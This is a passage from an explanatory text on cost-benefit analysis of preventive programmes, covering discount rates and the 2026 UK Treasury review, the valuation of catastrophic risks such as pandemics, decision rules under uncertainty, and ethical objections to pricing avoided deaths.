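where r is the yearly discount rate after inflation. At 3%, £103 next year is worth £100 now.

Suppose the region can spend £10m now on a sea wall that will avoid £20m of damage in 30 years.

| Discount rate | (1 + r)^30 | Present value of £20m | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
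| 3.5% | 2.81 | £7.1m | 0.71 |
| 3% | 2.43 | £8.2m | 0.82 |
| 1.5% | 1.56 | £12.8m | 1.28 |

The wall is the same in every row, and only the rate decides whether it passes. The break-even rate is about 2.3%.

The discount rate matters less when benefits start early. If the wall instead avoided £600,000 of damage every year for 30 years, the benefits would total only £18m, but the benefit-cost ratio would be 1.10 at a rate of 3.5% and 1.44 at 1.5%.

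### Impatience, growth and risk

The UK Treasury has based its rate on the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg + L.

Each part of the formula represents a different reason to discount. The table shows the values behind the UK's long-standing rate of 3.5%, and how much each reason alone would reduce the £20m.

| Reason | Term | Value | £20m in 30 years is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
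| Impatience | δ | 0.5% | £17.2m |
| Growth | μ × g | 1 × 2% = 2% | £11.0m |
| Risk | L | 1% | £14.8m |
| All three | r | 3.5% | £7.1m |

The term δ is the rate of pure time preference, which gives people's wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later.

The growth term is included because people are expected to be richer in future and so gain less from an extra pound. The symbol g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. When μ is 1, an extra pound adds half as much to the wellbeing of someone who consumes twice as much. Growth of 2% a year makes people 81% richer after 30 years, so an extra pound then adds as much wellbeing as 55p does today (1 ÷ 1.81).

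The rule follows from a short calculation. If an extra pound adds c^(−μ) to the wellbeing of someone whose consumption is c, and consumption grows at rate g, then a pound in t years adds e^(−μgt) times as much wellbeing as a pound today. Discounting for impatience at rate δ multiplies this by e^(−δt). The result is e^(−(δ + μg)t), which is a discount rate of δ + μg. The Treasury then added L for the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out a project's benefits.

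Before 2003, HM Treasury based its rate on the return that money would have earned in the private sector. The argument for this is that prevention competes with other investments. If £10m earned 4% a year after inflation, it would grow to £32.4m in 30 years, and the region could pay for the £20m of flood damage and have £12.4m left. But somebody would have to keep the money invested for 30 years, and an investment that returns 4% usually carries some risk. In June 2026, inflation-protected 30-year UK government bonds yielded about 2.2%. At that rate £10m grows to £19.2m, slightly less than the damage the wall would prevent.

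### The 2026 review and the Treasury's response

In December 2025 the Treasury asked two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review its rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3% for standard projects. They cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, because the old figure was the average for 1949 to 1999 and growth has since been slower. They raised μ to 1.25, kept δ at 0.5%, and subtracted 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

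0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They compared this result with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on a discount rate of 2% for risk-free benefits. They then added 1 percentage point for risk, bringing the rate to 3%.

The old L was also 1%, but it covered an unspecified mixture of human extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete. Freeman and Groom use the new 1% for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. Estimates were about 0.5% from theory based on wellbeing, 1.9% from financial markets and closer to 1% from survey answers. The sea wall passes at 2%, with a ratio of 1.10, but fails if any of these three figures is added for risk.

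HM Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The government agreed to review the rate every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, but not the other three.

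Cutting the headline rate does not by itself bring in the review's other proposals, such as a lower rate for protection against crises. Officials can use that lower rate for a pandemic programme only if the new guidance specifically allows it.

### Why protection in a crisis is worth more

Freeman and Groom proposed a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, whose benefits are largest when society is worst off. The reason is that an extra pound adds more to people's wellbeing when they are poor. If a crisis halves everyone's consumption and μ is 1.25, a pound is worth about 2.4 times (2^1.25) as much as in ordinary times.

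Suppose a country has a 1 in 10 chance of being in such a crisis 30 years from now. The three projects below each have an expected benefit of £20m in that year. The last column converts that benefit into pounds of ordinary-time value, before discounting for the 30-year wait.

| Project | Benefit in ordinary times | Benefit in a crisis | Value in ordinary-time pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway that nobody uses in a crisis | £22.2m | £0 | £20.0m |
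| Guaranteed payment | £20m | £20m | £22.8m |
| Emergency stockpile | £0 | £200m | £47.6m |

The possibility of a crisis makes even the guaranteed payment more valuable, because some of the money may reach people when they badly need it. The rare-disaster term accounts for this by lowering the rate for every project by half a percentage point. The stockpile gets a further reduction because its benefits come only in the crisis. Freeman and Groom therefore subtract 0.5 percentage points for risk instead of adding the usual 1, so the stockpile's rate falls from 2% to 1.5% instead of rising to 3%.

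A lower rate is a rough way to allow for this. Using 1.5% instead of 3% raises the present value of a benefit 30 years away by 55%. For a benefit five years away, the increase is only 8%, although a pandemic in five years could leave people just as poor as one in 30 years. The lower rate therefore undervalues protection that people may need soon. Freeman and Groom note that analysts can instead adjust the benefit itself for risk before discounting it, as the table does. That would suit a stockpile better, but analysts would have to estimate how likely the crisis is and how poor it would leave people.

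### Which prevention counts as social insurance

Freeman and Groom's examples include pandemic preparedness, protection in wartime and measures to prevent the largest terrorist attacks. A department would need the Treasury's permission to use a 1.5% discount rate, and would have to show that its project protects against severe risks to society as a whole. Some such restriction is necessary because a department has a strong reason to describe its project as insurance if the project fails a cost-benefit test at 3% but passes at 1.5%.

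Most preventive programmes would not qualify. Stop-smoking services and diabetes classes keep people healthy in good years as well as bad ones. The flood sirens avert about ten deaths every year, and a flood in one region hardly changes the country's average income. The sea wall would need a special argument to qualify, for example that it protects a port without which the whole economy would shrink.

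Some programmes provide benefits both in ordinary years and in a crisis. Suppose a £10m laboratory tracks seasonal flu and would also detect a new pandemic early. In 30 years it will provide an expected £12m of routine benefits and £8m of benefits in a pandemic. Discounting everything at 3% gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.82. Discounting the routine benefits at 3% and the pandemic benefits at 1.5% gives £4.9m plus £5.1m, so the laboratory just breaks even. Freeman and Groom assign one rate to a whole project, but splitting the benefits follows the same economic logic, and departments then gain less by labelling a whole project as crisis protection to get the lower rate.

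The argument for the lower rate assumes that a disaster makes people poorer, so it does not cover every disaster. A disease might kill many people and leave the survivors' incomes unchanged. Preventing those deaths would be a very large benefit, but an extra pound would be worth no more than usual to the survivors.

### Benefits more than thirty years away

Since 2003, the Treasury has used lower discount rates for distant years. Each rate in the table applies only to the years in its column, so an analyst discounts a benefit in year 100 at three rates in turn.

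| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Value today of £100m in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, before the review | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £5.1m |
| Proposed, standard | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £7.8m |
| Proposed, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £33.9m |

The rates fall because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1%, if growth turns out to be slow, or 3%, if it is fast. A benefit of £100 in 100 years is then worth either £37 or £5 today. The average is £21, which is what a single rate of about 1.6% would give. For a benefit in ten years, the same method gives a rate just under 2%. Over long periods, the fast-growth case contributes so little to the average that the slow-growth case largely determines it.

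Freeman and Groom tested this reasoning on British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs were too small to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. The decline depends on the possibility that growth will stay lower for a very long time. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Their proposed discount rates therefore fall by 0.75 percentage points, rather than the full point in the old schedule.

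They advise against using a standard discount rate beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate compound. A benefit of £100m in 200 years is worth £1.9m today at a constant 2%, but £1.2m at 2.25%, and no evidence is good enough to distinguish between those two rates.

They recommend "explicit welfare analysis" instead, both for these very distant effects and for the largest and most complex projects, such as nuclear decommissioning. An analyst would describe how well off people might be in various futures, with and without the project, and compare total wellbeing. This avoids a weakness of the Ramsey rule, which takes the growth rate as given. A project that prevents an economic collapse changes growth, so a discount rate that assumes steady growth leaves out much of the project's benefit. The analyst still has to assign probabilities to the futures, which is especially hard for catastrophes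 that have never happened.

For irreversible losses such as extinction, Freeman and Groom prefer "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open until more is known.

### The separate rate for health

When the review appeared in June 2026, the Treasury's discount rate for health benefits was 1.5%. This includes 0.5% for impatience and 1% for risk but leaves out growth, on the argument that people value a year of healthy life no less when they are richer.

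Discounting health is also disputed because people cannot save or trade health as they can money, as Hayden Holmes points out in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. He adds that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later, which is the opposite of impatience.

Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate. Analysts would convert health into money, let its value rise as people get richer, and then discount it like any other benefit. A QALY gained in 30 years, at the Treasury's value of £70,000, shows what this would change:

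| Method | Value today |
|---|---|
| Separate health rate of 1.5% | £44,800 |
| Value rises 2% a year, discounted at 3.5% | £45,200 |
| Value rises 2% a year, discounted at 3% | £52,200 |
| Value stays at £70,000, discounted at 3% | £28,800 |

At the old standard rate, the two methods give almost the same answer. At 3%, the new method makes preventive health programmes look better, provided analysts raise the value of a QALY each year. If they don't, the benefit falls by almost half. Freeman and Groom accept 2% as a reasonable default but want research on how much more people will pay for health as their incomes rise.

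### Discounting rules in the United States

The US government uses different rates for different decisions. For spending programmes, agencies follow Circular A-94, and the White House budget office updates some of the circular's rates whenever the federal budget's interest and inflation assumptions change. Its director issued the latest set, *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026), on 6 March. Federal water projects have their own rate, which rose from 3% to 3.25% for the year to September 2026, according to *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (PRIA, 2026). At 3.25%, the sea wall would have a ratio of 0.77.

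A separate document, Circular A-4, covers regulations. Under its 2003 version, agencies were to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced these with 2% in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate the 2003 version. The sea wall's benefit-cost ratio is 1.10 at 2% and 0.26 at 7%, so a change of president can alter the estimated value of long-term prevention more than new evidence about whether it works.

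### The dispute over pure time preference

Philosophers object mainly to δ, the part of the discount rate that represents impatience. Ramsey himself thought it ethically indefensible to give wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later. With δ at 0.5% a year, one death today counts as much as 12 deaths 500 years from now. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared discounting for time alone to discounting people's suffering by how many miles away they live, which nobody proposes.

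One defence appeals to human nature. Matthew Taylor, also of York Health Economics Consortium, points out that children count the days to their birthdays and adults put off going to the dentist. But these are choices people make about their own lives, and they do not show that people alive now may give less weight to the deaths of people not yet born.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued more convincingly that treating all generations equally would demand too much of the present one. In a simple model where investments always earn the same return, a society with no pure time preference should save 1 ÷ μ of its income. If μ is 1.25, it should save 80%. Hardly anyone thinks people today have a duty to live on a fifth of their income for the sake of descendants who will probably be richer.

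This is a good reason to limit what one generation owes the next, but it does little to justify a δ of 0.5%. If investments earn 5%, the same model with δ at 0.5% still requires people to save 72% of their income. Parfit argued that governments can openly set a limit on sacrifice without pretending that later deaths are less bad.

Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5% but acknowledged that there is little good evidence of what the public prefers. The Treasury had asked for a second calculation, with δ at zero, for very long-term projects. Freeman and Groom would drop this calculation and have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. These figures would show ministers when each generation pays and benefits, but ministers would also need the break-even rate to see how close a project such as the sea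 wall is to passing.

Setting δ to zero would lower the standard rate from 3% to 2.5%, but the sea wall's benefit-cost ratio would still be below 1, at 0.95. Over 200 years, however, a δ of 0.5% removes 63% of a benefit's value.

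## Valuing protection against rare catastrophes

Analysts can compare flood deaths before and after warning sirens are installed, but they have few or no past cases of severe pandemics and nuclear wars to compare. These catastrophes could also make everyone much poorer, so preventing one could break the usual formulas' assumption that a programme barely changes people's wealth.

### The ordinary method applied to pandemics

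Analysts normally calculate

expected benefit = probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss averted.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used this approach to value spare factories that could make vaccines quickly. They took the relative frequency of small and large epidemics from records going back to 1600, and the overall frequency from the most recent 20 years. They estimate that the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 is about 1% a year.

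They valued each death at $1.3m, a worldwide figure for the value of a statistical life. To predict lost output, they fitted a line through five past epidemics, and they assumed lost schooling would rise in proportion. On these assumptions, future pandemics cost the equivalent of $712bn a year, and deaths account for 73% of that.

To judge the factories, they considered only the next pandemic at least half as deadly as Covid-19. After weighting by its probability in each future year and discounting at 4%, they put the expected loss at $8.4tn. The world would spend $60bn at the start and $5bn a year on upkeep. It could then vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it waited for the pandemic before building. This would avert a further 6.4% of the expected loss:

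$8.4tn × 6.4% = about $539bn.

The extra cost has a present value of only $35bn, because the owners could rent out the factories between pandemics and governments would later need less emergency spending. The net gain is $504bn, and the benefit-cost ratio is about 15. Companies have little reason to build the factories themselves. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while one estimate put the social value of capacity to make one more course a year at $5,800 in early 2021. But a large country has reason to act alone. The United States, for example, would gain $61bn from its own programme.

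| Change to the assumptions | Net gain |
|---|---|
| None | $504bn |
| Half the probability of a pandemic | $293bn |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045bn |
| No limit on severity short of extinction | $1,255bn |

The programme still passes unless pandemics are about 20 times less likely than Glennerster and colleagues think. Their main estimate assumes that no pandemic can be deadlier than the highest credible figure for the 1918 flu, which is 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The last row, which removes that limit, is more troubling because about 60% of the gain then comes from preventing deaths in pandemics deadlier than any in their data.

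### Why large risks need a different value

The pandemic estimates imply an average of about 240,000 deaths a year worldwide, or 3 in 100,000 people. That risk is small enough to price with the value of a statistical life. The same value would not suit a decision about a 1 in 10 chance of death, and some researchers put the risk from AI that high.

A simple measure of wellbeing shows the difference. Suppose a resident of the flood region spends £20,000 a year. Let c be her spending as a fraction of that amount, and let her wellbeing be 101 − 1/c if she lives and 0 if she dies. This is a version of the function in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008). At her current spending, c is 1, her wellbeing is 100, and a small increase in c raises her wellbeing by about the same amount. The value of a statistical life is therefore 100 years of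 spending, or £2m, as in the earlier example.

If she faces a probability p of dying this year, the largest share w of her spending that she would give up to remove it satisfies

101 − 1 ÷ (1 − w) = 100 × (1 − p), so

w = 100p ÷ (1 + 100p).

| Risk removed | £2m × risk | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £20 | £20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £2,000 | £1,818 |
| 1 in 100 | £20,000 | £10,000 |
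| 1 in 10 | £200,000 | £18,182 |

When the risk is 1 in 10, multiplying it by £2m gives eleven times what she would pay. For a million residents, the same calculation gives £200bn, although together they spend only £20bn a year. She could raise her limit by selling her house or borrowing, but she would still have one.

An analyst should therefore compare the programme's cost with the last column. Large risks remain just as serious, since removing a risk of 1 in 10 still adds ten times as much to her expected wellbeing as removing a risk of 1 in 100. For extinction, even the last column is incomplete, because it includes only what people alive now would pay for their own survival.

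### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, however unlikely they are. His "dismal theorem" assumes that the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people approach destitution. It also assumes that people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and that the damage has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, people today should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption for one guaranteed unit in the future.

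Uncertainty about the spread creates a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as outcomes get worse. If shocks follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, a shock of six standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the true standard deviation is twice as large, the same shock becomes more than 13,000 times as likely. More data would help, but extreme events are rare by definition, so most data come from ordinary ones.

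Whether a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. The table below uses the function above, in which a fall in spending from 1 to c reduces wellbeing by 1/c − 1, but does not yet limit the loss at death.

| Spending left | Loss of wellbeing | Probability A | Adds to expected loss | Probability B | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
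| 1% | 99 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| All further steps | | | almost nothing | | no limit |

In case A the total settles at about 0.10. In case B every further step adds another 0.10, so the total grows without limit. The tails in Weitzman's model are even fatter than those in case B, because he assumes the uncertainty applies to the logarithm of consumption.

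Weitzman's example was global warming. He pooled 22 studies and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, which gave a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude, and later research has narrowed the range. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5°C of warming.

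Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10tn to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, a conclusion nobody accepts. A fat tail also doesn't by itself make the expected loss infinite. Case A has a fat tail, but its expected loss is finite unless people are more averse to poverty than the table assumes. Nordhaus adds that past collapses in consumption do not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply, and that ancient climate data put an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide.

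His most useful objection is that the theorem does not include the effects of policy, so an infinite expected loss does not show that spending more would reduce it. For example, if the worst asteroids cannot be stopped, they should not affect how much a government spends on stopping asteroids.

Weitzman had anticipated the complaint about infinity. An analyst can remove the infinity by assuming a limit on how bad an outcome can be, but the answer then depends on that limit. If the worst outcome is death, with a loss of 100 units of wellbeing as for the resident above, the expected loss in case B is 0.20. If the worst outcome is the end of civilisation, with a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 0.30. With a fatter tail, in which the probability only halves at each step, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 units increases the expected loss from 1.1 to 5.6. Weitzman (2011) wrote that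 he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

Weitzman's case for counting the tail is persuasive, but so is Nordhaus's case against unlimited spending. In the pandemic estimate, for example, removing the limit on severity more than doubles the programme's value, but the expected loss stays finite because a pandemic cannot kill more people than exist.

### Several catastrophes at once

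A government may find equally good programmes against pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the usual rule of funding every programme whose benefits exceed its costs can fail when the programmes are large.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% later. Wellbeing in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption, and future wellbeing is not discounted.

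| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each programme passes a cost-benefit test when judged alone, because people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent one catastrophe while the other still threatened them. Once they have paid for one programme, they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other catastrophe, which is less than the second programme costs. The best choice is therefore to prevent only one, even though the two catastrophes are identical.

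Two effects make the second programme less worthwhile. People who have already given up 35% of their consumption find a further sacrifice more painful. Because they have prevented the first catastrophe, they also expect to be richer later, so the second catastrophe would do less harm to their wellbeing.

In a fuller model with random catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that benefits add while costs multiply, provided analysts measure both as proportional changes in wellbeing. To find the best set of programmes for seven possible catastrophes, an analyst then has to compare all 128 combinations, including the option of preventing none. Starting with the best single programme can lead to the wrong set.

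They tried this with rough figures for a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. All seven prevention programmes passed when judged alone. When they are judged together, a society with moderate aversion to risk should leave out climate change and earthquakes. One with high aversion should pay to prevent a climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Several of the figures are little more than guesses, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the threats.

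The usual rule remains a good approximation when the programmes are small and few. Spending $60bn on vaccine factories uses less than 0.1% of one year's world output, so the world can still pay for asteroid detection. But many small programmes can add up to a large one. If society can choose from many identical programmes that each cost 1.5% of consumption and are each worth 2%, it should fund only 17 of them.

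### Estimating probabilities without frequencies

Martin and Pindyck had plenty of data on storms, but for nuclear terrorism they based their rate of 4% a year on the opinions of several authors. No such attack happened in the ten years from 2016 to 2025. If the 4% rate was right, the chance of ten years without an attack was still 66%, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against the estimate.

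Experts can disagree widely about the risk of the same system failing. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from engineers and the lower ones from managers. The programme ultimately lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate close to the engineers' estimates.

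Forecasting tournaments are one way to find out whose judgement to trust. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over about two decades and found that most did little better than simple rules. In later tournaments, he and his colleagues identified "superforecasters" who were consistently more accurate. But most questions in those tournaments were about events in the next year or so, and people who forecast elections well may not be good at estimating the chance of extinction by 2100.

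Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. The chance of that result is 37% if she is right and 90% if the true probability of each disaster is 0.1%. It would take several hundred such forecasts to tell the two probabilities apart with much confidence. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median expert on catastrophic risks gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, and months of discussion did little to close the gap.

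Near misses provide some data, but analysts still have to judge how close each one came. If a country's nuclear forces have had ten serious false alarms in 70 years, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war, the risk is about 1 in 700 a year. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, the same ten alarms imply a risk of about 1 in 70 a year. People also tend to take a near miss as reassurance. Before the Challenger accident, shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and some managers treated those flights as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

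Models can combine scattered evidence, as Glennerster and colleagues did with epidemics. Their estimate for large pandemics depends on the assumption that the ratio of large to small epidemics has stayed the same since 1600. Antibiotics or laboratory accidents could have changed that ratio, and too few large pandemics have happened recently to check whether it did change. Adding more models does not help much if they share data and assumptions. Weitzman gave equal weight to 22 climate studies that were not fully independent of one another.

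These estimates can be useful without being precise. An official who doubts the 1% figure for pandemics only has to decide whether the true probability could be 20 times lower. Estimates do sometimes differ by that much, as the shuttle shows, and some programmes have much narrower margins for error.

### Decision rules that do without probabilities

Suppose engineers cannot agree on the chance that an old dam above the flood region will fail in the next 50 years. Failure would cause £100m of damage. The region could build a spillway for £5m, which would reduce the damage to £40m, or rebuild the dam wall for £20m, which would reduce it to £10m. The table shows the cost of each plan plus the damage, without discounting.

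| Plan | Total cost if the dam holds | Total cost if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £100m | £70m |
| Spillway | £5m | £45m | £15m |
| Rebuild | £20m | £30m | £20m |

An official who trusted an estimate of the chance of failure would choose the option with the lowest expected cost. That means doing nothing if the chance is below 8.3%, building the spillway if it is between 8.3% and 50%, and rebuilding if it is above 50%.

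A cautious official might instead choose the plan with the least bad worst case, a rule called **minimax**. She would rebuild the wall, since its £30m total is the lowest in the failure column. But she would make the same choice even if the chance of failure were one in a million. If the true chance is 1%, rebuilding has an expected total cost of £20.1m, compared with £1m for doing nothing.

Under **minimax regret**, she compares each plan with the best plan for the same future. If the dam fails, doing nothing costs £70m more than rebuilding, so its regret is £70m. She then chooses the spillway, because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other plan. This is less extreme than minimax, but the spillway still costs £4.4m more than doing nothing if the chance of failure is 1%.

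Adding a plan that nobody will choose can also change how minimax regret ranks the others. Suppose a builder offers a £24m wall that would prevent all damage. The spillway's largest regret rises to £21m, because in a failure it would cost £45m, compared with £24m for the new wall. Rebuilding's largest regret stays at £20m, and the new wall's is £24m. The official now switches from the spillway to rebuilding, although neither plan has changed, so anyone who controls the list of options can influence the decision.

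**Robust decision-making**, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation helped develop, tests plans on a computer against thousands of possible futures. For the dam, these might combine different rainfall, rates of wear and numbers of houses downstream. Analysts then look for the conditions in which each plan fails and try to improve it. They might find that the spillway works unless rainfall rises by a third, and suggest building it now with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. The aim is a plan that performs acceptably in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

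This takes much more time and expertise than calculating a single expected value. Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable and which futures to test. If half the simulated futures include extreme rainfall, a plan that works in extreme rainfall will look robust, even if such rainfall is very unlikely. Probabilities that nobody has stated or defended then influence the decision.

The official may not need any of these rules. If the most pessimistic engineer puts the chance of failure at 3%, every estimate is below the 8.3% break-even point, so doing nothing has the lowest expected cost whichever engineer is right. If the estimates run from 1% to 20%, the best plan depends on which estimate is right, and it may be worth paying for an inspection of the dam before she chooses.

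## Objections to pricing avoided harm, and the replies

The flood programme's benefit-cost ratio depends on a price for safety, added up over a million people. Unreliable survey answers are one reason to distrust the result, but some critics would object even if the surveys were perfect. They think money is the wrong measure for avoided deaths, or that adding up the amounts treats some people unfairly.

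### Goods that share no common scale

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value different things in different ways. They love their children, respect their colleagues and use their umbrellas. A price suits an umbrella because its owner would swap it for something equally useful, but a parent who put a price on a child would misunderstand what a child is. Philosophers call goods incommensurable when no single scale can measure them all.

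Anderson also doubts that economists can infer from wages how much workers value their safety. The roofer who takes a riskier job for an extra £200 a year may have a family to support, in which case his choice reflects a duty rather than the price he puts on his safety. He may also care about who created the danger and whether he had any say in it, but the calculation includes neither.

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling apply a similar objection to regulation. Economists often say they price only small risks, not lives. Ackerman and Heinzerling answer that safety rules are meant to prevent actual deaths, and that the people who die are particular people even if nobody could have named them beforehand. They want officials to weigh costs and benefits as a whole without converting everything into money.

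The usual reply is that a limited budget forces a choice anyway. Suppose the flood region pays £10m for sirens that save ten people but refuses £30m for a barrier that would save another five. It has accepted a cost of £1m per death averted and rejected a cost of £6m, even if nobody wrote those figures down. Leaving them unstated can lead to avoidable deaths. If one department spends £10m to save one person while another turns down a programme that would save ten for the same money, moving the £10m would save nine more people.

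Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by reallocating money in this way among 185 measures. Ackerman and Heinzerling objected that most of the environmental measures on the list had never taken effect, so nobody was spending the money that the estimate reallocated. This objection weakens the estimate but not the argument about the two departments.

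However, choosing between two goods doesn't prove that they can be measured on the same scale. Someone can choose to become a musician instead of a lawyer without being able to say what salary would have changed her mind. The region's two decisions show roughly what it would pay for flood safety that year, but not that the same figure suits a danger that a company imposes on people without asking them.

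### Why the rich count for more, and how weights correct it

Willingness to pay rises with income, so rich people's safety counts for more in an unweighted total. Suppose the region can install sirens in only one of two districts, each with 100,000 residents and the same flood risk. The national median income is £30,000, and people will pay for safety in proportion to their income.

| District | Median income | Each would pay | Total | Weight | Weighted total |
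|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | £60,000 | £40 | £4.0m | 0.41 | £1.6m |
| Poor | £15,000 | £10 | £1.0m | 2.46 | £2.5m |

Without weights, the sirens go to the rich district, although they would save just as many people in the poor one. The weights come from a formula in the guidance of HM Treasury:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. Officials who use weights must also show the unweighted figures.

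A simpler correction is to value everyone's safety equally. British departments do this by using one average value for a prevented death. They treat travel time similarly, and HM Treasury notes that an hour saved on a commute is worth £16 in every part of the country. If the analyst values the sirens at £25 per resident, each district's total is £2.5m. She should not also apply the weights to these values, because that would correct for income twice and count safety in the poor district six times as much as safety in the rich one.

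Valuing protection equally for rich and poor can harm poor people when they have to pay for it themselves, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out. If sirens cost £20 per resident, they pass a cost-benefit test that values them at £25 per resident. But if the poor district pays through a local levy, each resident is charged £20 for something they would have paid only £10 for, so by their own judgement they lose £10. The problem largely disappears if national taxpayers pay.

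The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposes a more thorough correction in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). An analyst would estimate how well each person's life is going, counting health as well as income, and then give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. This view is called prioritarianism. The Treasury's formula reflects only the greater value of money to poor people, whereas Adler's method can give priority to someone who is comfortably off but very ill. His method requires comparing wellbeing between people and making an ethical judgement about how much priority the worse off should get.

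The economist Arnold Harberger warned in 1978 that weights can justify wasteful projects. With the weights in the table, a project passes even if it takes £5 from a rich resident to give £1 to a poor one. Giving the poor resident the £5 in cash would be much better. Harberger's objection is a good one if the government would hand over the cash, but often it would not. A minister who sees both the weighted and unweighted figures can at least tell when the case for a project depends on who gains.

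### Small gains for many and a grave loss for a few

Suppose engineers could protect the region's main town by digging a channel that sends floodwater into a hamlet of twenty people. The channel would pass a cost-benefit test, because the region's million other residents would gain £5 each, or £5m in total, while the people in the hamlet would lose homes worth £3m.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a starker example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician called Jones lies under fallen equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching. An analyst who adds up the viewers' enjoyment will reach the opposite conclusion if the audience is large enough.

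Economists sometimes defend the channel on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers and still be £2m better off, but the hamlet's residents still lose if nobody pays them. Actual compensation is a better answer, but some residents might refuse to leave at any price, and no payment can compensate somebody for being killed. A government can therefore rule out options that violate people's rights and use cost-benefit analysis only to compare the rest. The economist Amartya Sen, who defends the basic approach in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), argues that evaluation can also take account of rights and of how an outcome comes about.

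The objection is weaker against most preventive programmes, where taxpayers bear the small losses and the people saved avoid the grave one. If no number of small losses can outweigh a death, then a levy of £500 per resident is as acceptable as one of £10, since losing £500 is also trivial compared with drowning. The region would then have to spend £500m a year to save ten people. The philosopher Alastair Norcross similarly argues that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one because it saves many drivers a little time.

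Drivers, though, share both the risk and the convenience. The people in the hamlet know in advance that the water is coming to them, and they get nothing in return, so adding up small gains is hardest to defend in cases like theirs.

### What people want as consumers and as citizens

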